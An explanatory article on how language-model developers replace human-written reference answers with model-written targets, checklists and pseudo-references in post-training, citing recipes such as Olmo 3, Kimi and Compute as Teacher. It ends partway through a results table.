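# Replacing human-written reference answers with model-derived targets in training

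## What is a reference answer, and what does it do in training?

A reference answer is a response that the developers of a language model treat as correct or exemplary for a given prompt. They either train the model to imitate it or score other answers against it. People wrote the reference answers for early chat assistants. Increasingly, models write them or produce substitutes, such as labels or lists of criteria. A model-derived target is anything a model produces in place of a human reference answer. How much replacing the human answer matters depends on what it was used for, and developers use reference answers in at least three very different ways.

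A patient with mild high blood pressure asks a chatbot how to manage it. The chatbot began as a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a large body of general text. Such a model may contain plenty of information about hypertension but not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy. It could likewise follow the patient's question with more questions from other patients.

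Post-training is everything developers do after this stage to turn the base model into an assistant. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.

### A text to imitate

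Suppose a physician writes the patient a short answer that recommends less salt, regular exercise and a follow-up appointment. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust $\theta$ so that the policy becomes more likely to produce exactly that text, token by token. They do this by minimizing the negative log-probability of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

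Here $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the physician's answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything the physician wrote before it. A token adds about 0.69 to the loss if the policy gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01, so the largest corrections come from tokens to which the policy assigns a low probability. Lambert notes that this is the same loss developers use in pretraining, except that here they normally mask the prompt. With the prompt masked, the policy learns to produce the physician's words and not the patient's.

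The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is good. If the physician forgot something important, the policy learns to omit it too. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the probability of the physician's opening words lowers the total probability of all other openings, including some that might be better, such as asking what medication the patient already takes.

The formula has no term for the answer's author either. Lambert writes the same sum for a common form of distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The only change is that $y$ comes from the stronger model. A developer can therefore replace the physician with a model without changing the training procedure.

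### A key to check against

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers, and each complete answer sampled from it is called a rollout. Some procedure gives each rollout a numerical score, the reward, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. A reference answer can then serve as an answer key for scoring, and the policy never has to reproduce its wording.

The procedure can be very simple on a verifiable task, one whose answers a program can check. In *Compute as Teacher*, Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) extract the final answer from each rollout on a mathematics problem and award 1 if it matches the reference's final answer and 0 otherwise. Free-text answers need more tolerant grading. The instructions for human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024) count an answer as correct if it means the same as one of the reference answers. If the reference answer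 is "December 20", then "December 20, in Paris" is correct provided the extra detail is not wrong, but "December" alone is incorrect.

The blood pressure question has no final answer to extract, and two excellent replies might hardly share a sentence. One remedy is to turn the reference answer into a checklist, a list of yes-or-no criteria for judging answers to that one prompt. (Papers often call it a rubric.) Jayalath and colleagues happen to use mild hypertension as their illustration. Their five criteria are that the answer

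- acknowledges the symptoms the user described,
- suggests changes to diet and exercise,
- recommends consulting a healthcare provider,
- avoids a definitive diagnosis,
- and has an empathetic and appropriate tone.

A judge then checks the rollout against each criterion on the list. Judges are language models that score answers, compare them, or check them against criteria. A rollout that meets every criterion except the one on diagnosis receives 4/5, or 0.8.

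With equal weights, an unwarranted diagnosis costs the policy no more than a brusque tone. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general formula in which each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, negative if the criterion describes a fault:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

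The term $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. If the criterion on diagnosis had a weight of 5 and the other four a weight of 1 each, the same rollout would receive 4/9, or about 0.44. So whoever sets the weights strongly influences what the policy learns, even if somebody else wrote the reference answer the checklist is based on.

A checklist also keeps only part of the reference answer. None of the five criteria covers whether the dietary advice is right, so a rollout with advice to eat more salt could pass the diet criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat checklist rewards as proxies for quality.

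Both papers turn rewards into training with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization. It samples several rollouts for the same prompt and compares each reward with the average of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Four rollouts with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 get values of about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training makes the 0.8 answer more likely and the 0.4 answer less likely. If all four had scored 0.6, the comparison would give the policy nothing to learn from. This is a real difference from imitation. A superb reference answer helps here only if some of the policy's own attempts come closer to it than others.

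### An aid to a judge

A judge can also compare two complete answers without a checklist, and developers can give it a reference answer as an example of a good response. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the reference helps. They had 11 open models judge pairs of answers from five datasets in which human annotators had already marked the better answer. Accuracy was the share of pairs on which the judge agreed with the annotators.

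The paper's own prompt averaged 73.7% without a reference answer and 79.1% with an answer by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model more capable than any of the 11 judges, and explicit instructions on how to use it. The instructions seem to have mattered a great deal, since an earlier prompt that supplied GPT-4o's answers with little guidance averaged only 74.0%. Weak judges gained most, with Mistral-7B rising from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B barely moved (85.6% to 85.9%) and Qwen-2.5-14B slipped from 83.3% to 82.4%. Human-edited references helped stronger judges too, in a smaller test on one deliberately difficult dataset.

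Guiding a judge this way can penalize useful content. The best-performing prompt instructs the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference answer. If the physician's text leaves out medication, a judge that follows this instruction should mark down a reply that mentions it, even if the patient would find that useful.

The same text can fill more than one role in a single pipeline. Shi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, answer 60,000 prompts for about $40 in total. They trained smaller models to imitate those answers, then used the same answers to guide the smaller models in judging their own later responses. Any recurring quirk or omission in DeepSeek-V3's answers could therefore affect the smaller models at both stages.

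### Writing, choosing and making rules

The physician could contribute to the blood pressure question without writing an answer, for example by reading two model-written replies and picking the better one. Records of such choices, whether made by a person or a judge, are called preference data. Developers commonly use them to fit a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. They usually assume that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. Under this assumption, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning can then use the score as its reward, even on prompts for which no person has compared answers.

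The physician could instead write a rule, either a criterion for this prompt alone, like the five above, or a principle for many prompts, such as "do not offer a diagnosis".

Developers can drop any one of these contributions and keep the others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes separate datasets for writing and choosing, with about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations and 33,000 with rankings of model outputs. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that learned from 150,000 manually labeled examples, each with three candidate answers. Annotators ranked the three answers but did not have to write any of them. Where an existing dataset offered only two, models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 generated the third.

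As Lambert describes Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model does the rest of the work on the data the method generates. A model repeatedly revises its own answer, each time using a principle from the list, and developers train on the final revision. A model also decides which of two answers fits a principle better, and those decisions become preference data. A claim that a developer has "replaced human data" is therefore hard to assess without knowing whether the developer replaced the answers, the choices between answers or the rules.

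### Who can supply the target

The target for the blood pressure question could come from a person, as in the physician's case. Human-written targets always come from particular people following someone's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and they acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" in general.

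A stronger model could write the answer instead, as DeepSeek-V3 did for the smaller models above. The model in training could also write it, by attempting the question several times and producing different answers. Developers then select one attempt or have a model merge several into a single answer, called a pseudo-reference. *Compute as Teacher* obtains its targets by merging. Finally, a model can work from principles that people wrote, as in Constitutional AI. This approach overlaps with the others because the model applying the principles may be a stronger one or the one in training. The physician who wrote "do not offer a diagnosis" then helps shape an answer that no physician has read.

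For this reason, the phrase "no human labels" needs some care. Ouyang and colleagues describe the 31,000 prompts of their reinforcement learning stage as "without any human labels", which is accurate about the prompts, but a reward model trained on human rankings scored every answer to them. Jayalath and colleagues write that their method "requires no human labels", and no person writes the reference answers or checklists their models learn from. However, the judge that applies the checklists is GPT-4o, which OpenAI aligned to human preferences in post-training, and all three of their starting models had already been instruction-tuned.

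These claims can still be true, but they describe only what people added at one stage. The models that do the scoring still reflect human judgment from earlier stages, including its faults. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit the biases and inconsistencies of the people who labeled the data. Comparing "human" with "model-made" targets therefore usually means comparing new human input on a prompt with older human input that reaches the prompt through a model.

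The physician and the model may well give the patient much the same advice. The model's answer is cheaper, and developers can generate thousands more by the evening. It could be better than the physician's if the physician was tired or in a hurry, or it could lack something that only a person who treats such patients would think to include. What do developers gain and lose when a model writes the target instead of a physician?

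## How far have developers moved away from human-written answers?

Developers who publish their recipes now have models write nearly all the answers that a new assistant learns to imitate. People still do a lot of work on training data, but more of it goes into prompts, principles, criteria and checking drafts. The most secretive companies publish few numbers, so it is harder to tell how far they have gone.

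### History: contractors and seed tasks

OpenAI had no good assistant to copy from when it built InstructGPT, which it described in March 2022. Customers rarely sent the older GPT-3 models prompts that resembled instructions, so OpenAI asked its contractors to write prompts as well as answers. Ouyang and colleagues had them write arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on the uses customers had described when applying for access. Customers then tried early models trained on these prompts and answers, and their prompts became the main source of new ones.

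Training on public datasets was cheaper than buying human answers, but it worked badly. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of them, T0 and FLAN, which attach instructions to standard language-processing tasks. On customers' prompts, the resulting models won 26.8% and 29.8% of comparisons with OpenAI's baseline, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. This was probably because the datasets' tasks differed from what customers wanted. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for brainstorming or for text such as stories, and only 6% asked for classification or for answers drawn from a supplied passage. In 2022, then, buying human answers was a sensible way to get training data that resembled customers' requests.

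Two papers published a day apart that December needed only a small number of human-written examples. As Yan recounts in *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, Self-Instruct started with 175 tasks that its researchers and their colleagues had written, each with an instruction and an expected response. The researchers showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time and had it continue the list. From the second round on, two of the eight were GPT-3's own. The researchers discarded new instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, and GPT-3 also wrote the responses. This produced 52,000 instructions, roughly 300 for every human-written task.

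One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found only 54% valid in every part. GPT-3 trained on the data still nearly matched an early InstructGPT model on a test of 119 tasks. The researchers said this was because even the faulty examples mostly had the right format or were partly correct.

The second paper, Unnatural Instructions, used only 15 human-written examples to produce 68,000 new ones, and a similar check found 56.5% of them correct. But the model that wrote them, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, had learned from contractors' demonstrations, so the result depended on many more than 15 human answers. Stanford's Alpaca project soon used a later OpenAI model and the 175 Self-Instruct tasks to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500.

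Meta's researchers reversed the roles in a method called instruction backtranslation. They took 502,000 passages of human-written text from the web, treated them as answers, and had a model write the prompts. The term "synthetic data" covers both this method and Self-Instruct, although only Self-Instruct uses model-written answers.

The large developers moved more gradually. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta still commissioned answers from annotators but stopped at 27,540. Its researchers had found that the model's own answers were often competitive with the annotators', so they shifted more of the annotation effort to comparing answers. In June 2024 NVIDIA reported that over 98% of the data it used to align Nemotron-4 340B was synthetic, a figure that covers all alignment data, not just answers. Humans supplied about 20,000 examples, half for supervised fine-tuning and half for learning preferences.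 A month later, in its Llama 3 report, Meta kept the name "supervised fine-tuning" but acknowledged that many of the targets came from models.

### Published recipes in 2025 and 2026

Some of the most detailed accounts come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases the training data for its Olmo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a fine-tuning set of 939,104 prompts, built from existing instruction datasets and synthetic data. Synthetic examples that mentioned a date cutoff seemed to teach the models to invent cutoff dates and to open answers with "As an AI language model". The institute removed those examples before training two of its four model sizes.

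In the next generation, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), models took over most of the pipeline. The table shows the recipe for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Size | What supplies the target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,268,468 examples | Mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese models, which write both the reasoning and the answer |
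| Preference tuning | 200,000 prompts | Qwen3 32B writes the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | Programs check math, code and precise instructions; Qwen3 32B judges chat |

In the first stage, the institute sometimes replaced human answers that were available. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote, and Meta had used 3,200 of its human-written pairs as seeds for backtranslation. For Olmo 3 Think, the institute kept 6,800 OpenAssistant prompts and had DeepSeek R1 write new reasoning and answers for them. The total of 2.27 million also includes many repeats. One set of 752,997 math examples contains up to 16 solutions to the same problem, so it may cover only about 47,000 different problems.

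In the preference stage, the institute assumed that the larger model's answer was better, and no person or judge model compared the answers. The assumption is reasonable on average, since the larger model averaged 83.2 on a set of benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1, but it must be wrong for some prompts. InstructGPT's contractors both wrote answers and ranked them. In this recipe, the two models write the answers, and the assumption about size replaces the ranking.

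The third stage still uses some human-written reference answers. For 7,129 prompts, about 7% of the total, the judge can compare the policy's answer with one that a subject expert originally wrote for a college-level examination. For another 7,129 prompts, the institute had GPT-4.1 rewrite older training examples and extract reference answers from them.

The institute also makes a version without long reasoning, Olmo 3 Instruct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of its recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples. Of these, 302,406 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, and 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Another 227,579 teach the model to use tools such as web search. For most of the tool-use data, OpenAI models generated the entire exchange, including the user's request and the tool's output. These inventories count examples by dataset,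 not by who wrote the answer, so they don't give an exact human share, but they leave little doubt that it is small for the Think model.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is less specific. For *Kimi K2.5* (2026), it generated candidate answers with two of its earlier models and unreleased in-house models that each specialized in one domain. It says the process also involved "human annotation", prompt engineering and several rounds of verification. In describing supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't report how many examples it used or what share came from humans, so the annotators could have written answers, corrected them or only checked them.

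Moonshot's next model, *Kimi K3*, came out in July 2026 and has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company first trained nine teacher models of its own, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one.

OpenAI gave exact counts for InstructGPT, but a year later, in its GPT-4 report of March 2023, it withheld all details of "dataset construction", citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether GPT-4 learned from more or fewer human answers than InstructGPT did.

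### Principles that generate answers

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, was an early way to generate training examples from written principles. In the original experiments, a model's judgments replaced human labels only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, applies the idea to models that reason before they answer. A model receives a user's prompt with the relevant text of OpenAI's safety rules, then writes reasoning that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A judge with access to the rules scores the result, and OpenAI keeps the better examples. It deletes the rules from the prompts before training on these examples, so the model learns to recall and apply rules it is not given. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the rules supplies the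 reward. OpenAI reported that the method needs no human-written answers or reasoning, although people wrote the rules.

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models. Anthropic said that Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. A single human-written document can therefore influence the prompts, the answers and the rankings of those answers. Anthropic did not say how much of Claude's training data is produced this way.

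Moonshot uses written criteria at the scoring stage. For tasks that no program can check, *Kimi K2.5* relies on judges that assess answers against what the company calls Kimi's values. These include helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail, strict instruction following and the "aesthetic quality" of what the model makes. The judges use several alternative sets of criteria, partly to keep the policy from overfitting to one set.

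If a contractor writes one bad answer, it mostly affects how the model responds to similar prompts, but a badly worded principle can affect thousands of answers, most of which its writer may never see. However, a principle is much easier to find and fix than a bad habit spread over 13,000 demonstrations, and outsiders can read it if the developer publishes it.

### What people do now

Much of the remaining human work starts from a model's draft. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that, for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote the responses for creative writing, role-play and simple questions, and human annotators verified them. Llama 3's annotators ranked pairs of answers and could then edit the one they preferred to improve it further.

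Companies also still sell human-written answers. Scale AI's *SFT*, a documentation page for customers who buy training data, describes a task with three parts: a prompt, a model's response and a "human written response", which it also calls the optimal response. In the sample task, a user asks how to bake a raspberry pie, the model refuses to help, and the annotator replaces the refusal with instructions. Annotators can also rate the model's response for truthfulness or tone and explain what was wrong with it. The page is evidence that such answers are on the market, but it doesn't show how many developers buy them.

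Annotators who write an answer from scratch have to decide what to include, but those who rewrite a model's draft may be tempted to keep its structure and fix only the obvious faults. Some of what developers buy as human writing may therefore come partly from the model, which matters for any comparison of human and model answers.

Experts increasingly write criteria for grading answers. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or nearly ten per conversation. HealthBench is an evaluation, not a training set, but training on checklists requires the same kind of work.

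Hiring shows signs of the same shift toward experts. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 data annotators. xAI told staff that it was scaling back generalist roles and would expand its team of specialists. One company's layoffs are weak evidence about the industry, and they don't show whether the specialists write answers, criteria or something else.

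Prompts come from more mixed sources. Ordinary users now supply many of them without being employed to write them, as in WildChat, which accounts for about 14% of the examples for Olmo 3 Instruct. Models write others. For nearly a tenth of the fine-tuning examples for Olmo 3 Think, a model wrote the prompt while adopting a persona, a short description of an imaginary user.

Finally, people still have to filter the answers that models write. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute wrote filters that remove answers mentioning other AI developers, answers that repeat themselves excessively, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or with "Chinese political values". A dataset written by American contractors would have little need for the political values filter, which is meant to remove opinions carried over from the models that wrote the answers. It can catch only the opinions that the institute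 thought to look for.

### Why developers switched

Saving money is the easiest motive to document. Alpaca's 52,000 examples cost about a cent each, which is too little to pay a contractor for a careful answer, although that price excludes what OpenAI had spent on the model that wrote them. Yan lists speed as a second advantage, and for some projects it probably matters more. A developer who changes a rule about medical advice can regenerate every affected answer within hours, whereas a team of contractors would need new instructions and weeks of work.

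Yan also mentions that synthetic data avoids relying on users' private data or copyrighted text. But it creates other legal problems, because providers of commercial models restrict what customers may do with the outputs. ByteDance lost access to its OpenAI account after using GPT data to train a model.

Developers' claims about the quality of synthetic data call for caution. In a survey, Yan writes that synthetic data often exceeds human annotators' work in quality and diversity, but also reports that nearly half the examples in the two pioneering datasets were faulty. The claim is much more plausible for later models. By the time Meta found Llama 2's answers competitive with its annotators', it had already trained the model on more than 27,000 of the annotators' best answers.

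In a rare case, human demonstrations seemed to make a Moonshot model worse. To teach Kimi K2.5 to work with images, the company tried adding human-designed examples of visual problem-solving to its fine-tuning data. The model generalized less well than one fine-tuned on text alone. Moonshot suggests that good visual examples may have been too scarce, and says hand-made ones are often limited to simple diagrams and basic operations such as cropping and rotating. It also thinks that earlier training on text and images together had made visual examples unnecessary at this stage. The company calls the experiments preliminary and gives no scores for them. They also don't compare human-written and model-written answers to the same prompts, so they are better evidence against narrow examples than against human ones.

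The last motive is that some targets are too hard or too long for people to write. During reinforcement learning, the Olmo 3 reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per answer, or roughly 7,500 English words. A person might need a full day to write one solution that long, and the fine-tuning set has over two million examples. Most people also don't write down every false start and check when they solve a problem, so contractors would have to write in a style few of them have ever used.

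DeepSeek raised a further objection in its work on R1, the model that later wrote many of Olmo's answers. Its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what a model discovers for itself, so they trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with no demonstrations. R1-Zero became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek put back a small set of readable examples, most of them model-written drafts that human annotators had cleaned up.

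## How does a model make its own targets and checklists?

For R1, DeepSeek's annotators cleaned up drafts that a model had written. A person can also write the answer and have a model rewrite it, which keeps most of the human contribution. Other methods need less from people. A model can copy a stronger model, vote on its own answers, pick or merge its best attempts, or write the checklist that its later answers have to meet. All of these methods still use some human input, although it can be easy to miss.

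### Rewriting a human answer

Developers sometimes rewrite correct answers because the human wording can differ too much from the model's own. Supervised fine-tuning makes the largest corrections on tokens the model gives low probability, so if a physician writes in clipped, unusual sentences, much of the training changes the model's style. This can also make the model lose other skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

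In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024), the model receives a question and the human answer, labeled "Reference Answer", and writes its own response using that answer as a guide. On math problems, a program then compares the final answer in the model's response with the one in the human answer. If they differ, the human answer stays in the training data.

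This check covers only the last line, so a rewrite could drop a helpful explanation or add a faulty step and still pass. The physician's advice on blood pressure has no last line to compare, so a developer would have to trust the rewrite or find another test.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses rewriting only for math problems the model can't solve alone. The model first tries each problem without help, and if it succeeds, its own solution replaces the expert's in the training data. If it fails, it tries again with guidance, and the expert's demonstration is used only if that attempt also fails.

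A fixed rewriting prompt may also produce a style that matches neither the person's writing nor the model's usual answers. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the rewriter by reinforcement learning. The method rewards rewrites that resemble the model's usual answers and differ from one another in meaning, provided they pass a check that they still fit the task.

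Cautious paraphrasing makes human-written solutions only slightly more predictable to a model. *Shape of Thought* (2025) had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model paraphrase such solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no new details. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, from 3.996 to 3.873, or about 3%. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A rewrite much closer to the model's own style would probably have to change the original text more.

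### Distillation

Distillation keeps the prompt but drops the human answer. Usually, the student model learns to imitate complete answers written by a teacher model. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that this trains the student only to continue text the teacher began, although in use it has to continue its own. After one odd choice of words, the student may be in a situation that its training never covered, which makes further mistakes more likely.

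On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer, $\hat{y}$. At each position the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities toward them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|\hat{y}|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat{y}|} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})\big)\right]$$

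Here $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. The target is a long series of probabilities. The teacher never writes an answer of its own, so there is no reference answer for anyone to read or correct.

People still supply the prompts, and the human answers and preferences that shaped the teacher influence the student indirectly. In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model, but the copy acting as teacher has extra information, such as a reference answer.

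### Majority vote

Without a stronger model or a reference answer, developers can treat agreement among a model's own attempts as a sign of correctness. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train this way on problems for which they have no answers. *TTVS* (2026), which adopts the same reward, gives it as two formulas:

$$y^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a), \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

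The policy answers a question $N$ times, and a program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each rollout. The most frequent answer, $y^*$, becomes the label. If five of eight rollouts end in 42, two in 40 and one in 36, the five receive a reward of 1 and the other three receive 0, even if 42 is wrong.

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on unlabeled problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, and its single-attempt accuracy rose by about 211% in relative terms. They measured this gain on the same problems they used for training, so it shows how much a model can improve on a set of questions without being given the answers, but not how well it would do on new ones.

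A model can learn from its own votes because a majority vote can be more reliable than a single attempt. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority will be correct about 73% of the time with nine rollouts, and about 98% of the time with 101. Training then teaches the model to give the winning answer on the first attempt.

But if the model is right only 40% of the time, nine rollouts produce a correct majority 27% of the time and 101 rollouts only about 2%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two errors involved. One is bad luck in sampling, where the vote differs from the answer the model favors overall. For two possible answers, they bound its probability $V$ by

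$$V \le \exp\left(-2m\left(\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of rollouts and $\rho$ the chance that a single rollout is correct. This error shrinks quickly as $m$ grows. The other is that the model favors a wrong answer, and no number of rollouts corrects that.

A nearly unanimous vote can still be wrong, because a model can confidently repeat the same mistake. Wang and colleagues propose a method that updates the model more cautiously when the vote is split. It equaled or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but it addresses only errors caused by chance in sampling.

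How often the majority is wrong depends on the problems. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) reports that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks. Voting then penalizes the rare correct attempts that the model should learn from.

People still choose the problems, and the problems must have short answers that a program can compare. Voting would not work on eight replies to the patient with high blood pressure, because each reply would be a different text and get only one vote.

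### Picking or merging attempts

Best-of-N selection works on any kind of text. The policy generates $N$ answers, a function $f$ scores each one, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the pseudo-reference. The quality of the pseudo-reference depends on $f$, which can be a judge's score, the model's own choice among its attempts, or a statistic such as perplexity.

Selection can't produce anything better than the best attempt. Suppose one reply to the patient covers salt and exercise but omits the follow-up appointment, and another mentions only the appointment. Choosing either one would lose good advice. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) therefore have a judge model combine the most informative parts of all the answers into a new one. Other researchers call this synthesis.

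Jayalath and colleagues compared selection and synthesis on three small models, with eight rollouts per question and no further training. For HealthBench, GPT-4o scored answers from 0 to 1 using physicians' checklists. MATH-500 figures are the share of 500 competition problems answered correctly. "Mutual predictability" means choosing the answer that is most predictable to the model given the other seven.

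| Method | HealthBench: Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500: Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Lowest perplexity | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Mutual predictability | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Majority vote | – | – | – | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Model picks its own best | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
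| Synthesis | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.53 |

Synthesis did best on HealthBench with all three models. But HealthBench suits synthesis, because a checklist gives credit for each item an answer covers, and a merged answer can include items from eight drafts. In the same paper's main results, synthesis scores only 0.39, 0.42 and 0.32 on HealthBench, so a three-point lead is weak evidence. The results for perplexity are clearer, since choosing the answer most predictable to the model was usually no better than choosing one at random, and for Qwen it was worse.

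The advantage is smaller on mathematics, and *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) argues for selection. It cites earlier work in which merged answers were often copies of one of the inputs. Selection is also easier to train. A developer can check every candidate once, in advance, and then reward the model for picking a correct one, whereas each merged answer is new and needs its own check.

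The figures from Jayalath and colleagues partly agree with this. On MATH-500, synthesis gave the same final answer as a majority vote on 95% of questions for Qwen and 93% for Gemma. When the two answers differed, synthesis was right 86% of the time for Qwen and 82% for Gemma. For Qwen, these figures roughly match the lead over majority voting shown in the table. For Gemma, they imply a lead of nearly five points, but the table shows only one.

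On about 1% of the questions, or roughly five of the 500, synthesis was correct although all eight rollouts were wrong, so no method that selects one of the rollouts could have been correct. One of these problems begins with dividing $\frac{1}{137} + 2i$ by $\frac{1}{137}$, which gives $1 + 274i$. One rollout left a stray 137 in the denominator, and another made a different error around the same step. The synthesized answer had the correct division and final result.

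Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.79 to just 0.80 when it had only one rollout to work from, but reached 0.85 when it merged eight. This suggests that the model uses the differences between its attempts, at least when it is capable enough to sort them out, rather than simply benefiting from an extra attempt.

### Compute as Teacher, step by step

Producing a merged answer takes nine generations and improves only one reply. Jayalath and colleagues' method, Compute as Teacher, uses merged answers to train the policy so that it later gives a comparable answer in one attempt. For a question like the one about blood pressure, a training step works as follows.

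1. The current policy writes eight rollouts.
2. A frozen copy of the model as it was before training merges them into one pseudo-reference.
3. The same frozen copy reads the pseudo-reference and writes at least five yes-or-no criteria.
4. A separate judge, GPT-4o, checks every rollout against every criterion. Five criteria and eight rollouts take 40 checks.
5. Group Relative Policy Optimization updates the policy, making the rollouts that met more criteria more likely.

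Each rollout's reward is the share of the criteria it meets. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how far each rollout's reward is above or below the group's average. Rewards of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0 would therefore produce the same advantages as 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Training pushes the policy toward the best attempt in the group, even if all of the attempts were poor.

On mathematics, steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary, because a program can check each final answer against the pseudo-reference.

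Using a frozen copy to make the targets keeps that step stable while the policy changes. The frozen copy doesn't see the patient's question when it merges the answers. The researchers left the question out partly so that the model wouldn't just answer it again. Including it had made a difference of only 0.004 in a preliminary test, but that test was on mathematics. In a medical conversation, a model that sees eight answers but not the question can't detect when all eight ignore something the patient asked.

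The prompt for writing criteria also leaves out the question, so any error in the pseudo-reference can become a requirement. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor asked for an admission note for a 71-year-old man with a stroke and supplied the details, including that he took warfarin and had high cholesterol. One of Qwen's criteria required the note to include "all relevant medications: warfarin, statin", though the doctor had not mentioned a statin. Another required the note to say that the patient had no chest pain and no recent falls, which the doctor had not mentioned either. A rollout that used only the details the doctor supplied would have scored lower on these criteria than one that made up the rest.

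The overall results were still good. The researchers held out 500 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations for testing and used the rest for training and validation. GPT-4o scored the test answers using the physicians' checklists.

| Model | Before training | Merging at the time of use | Fine-tuned on merged answers | Compute as Teacher |
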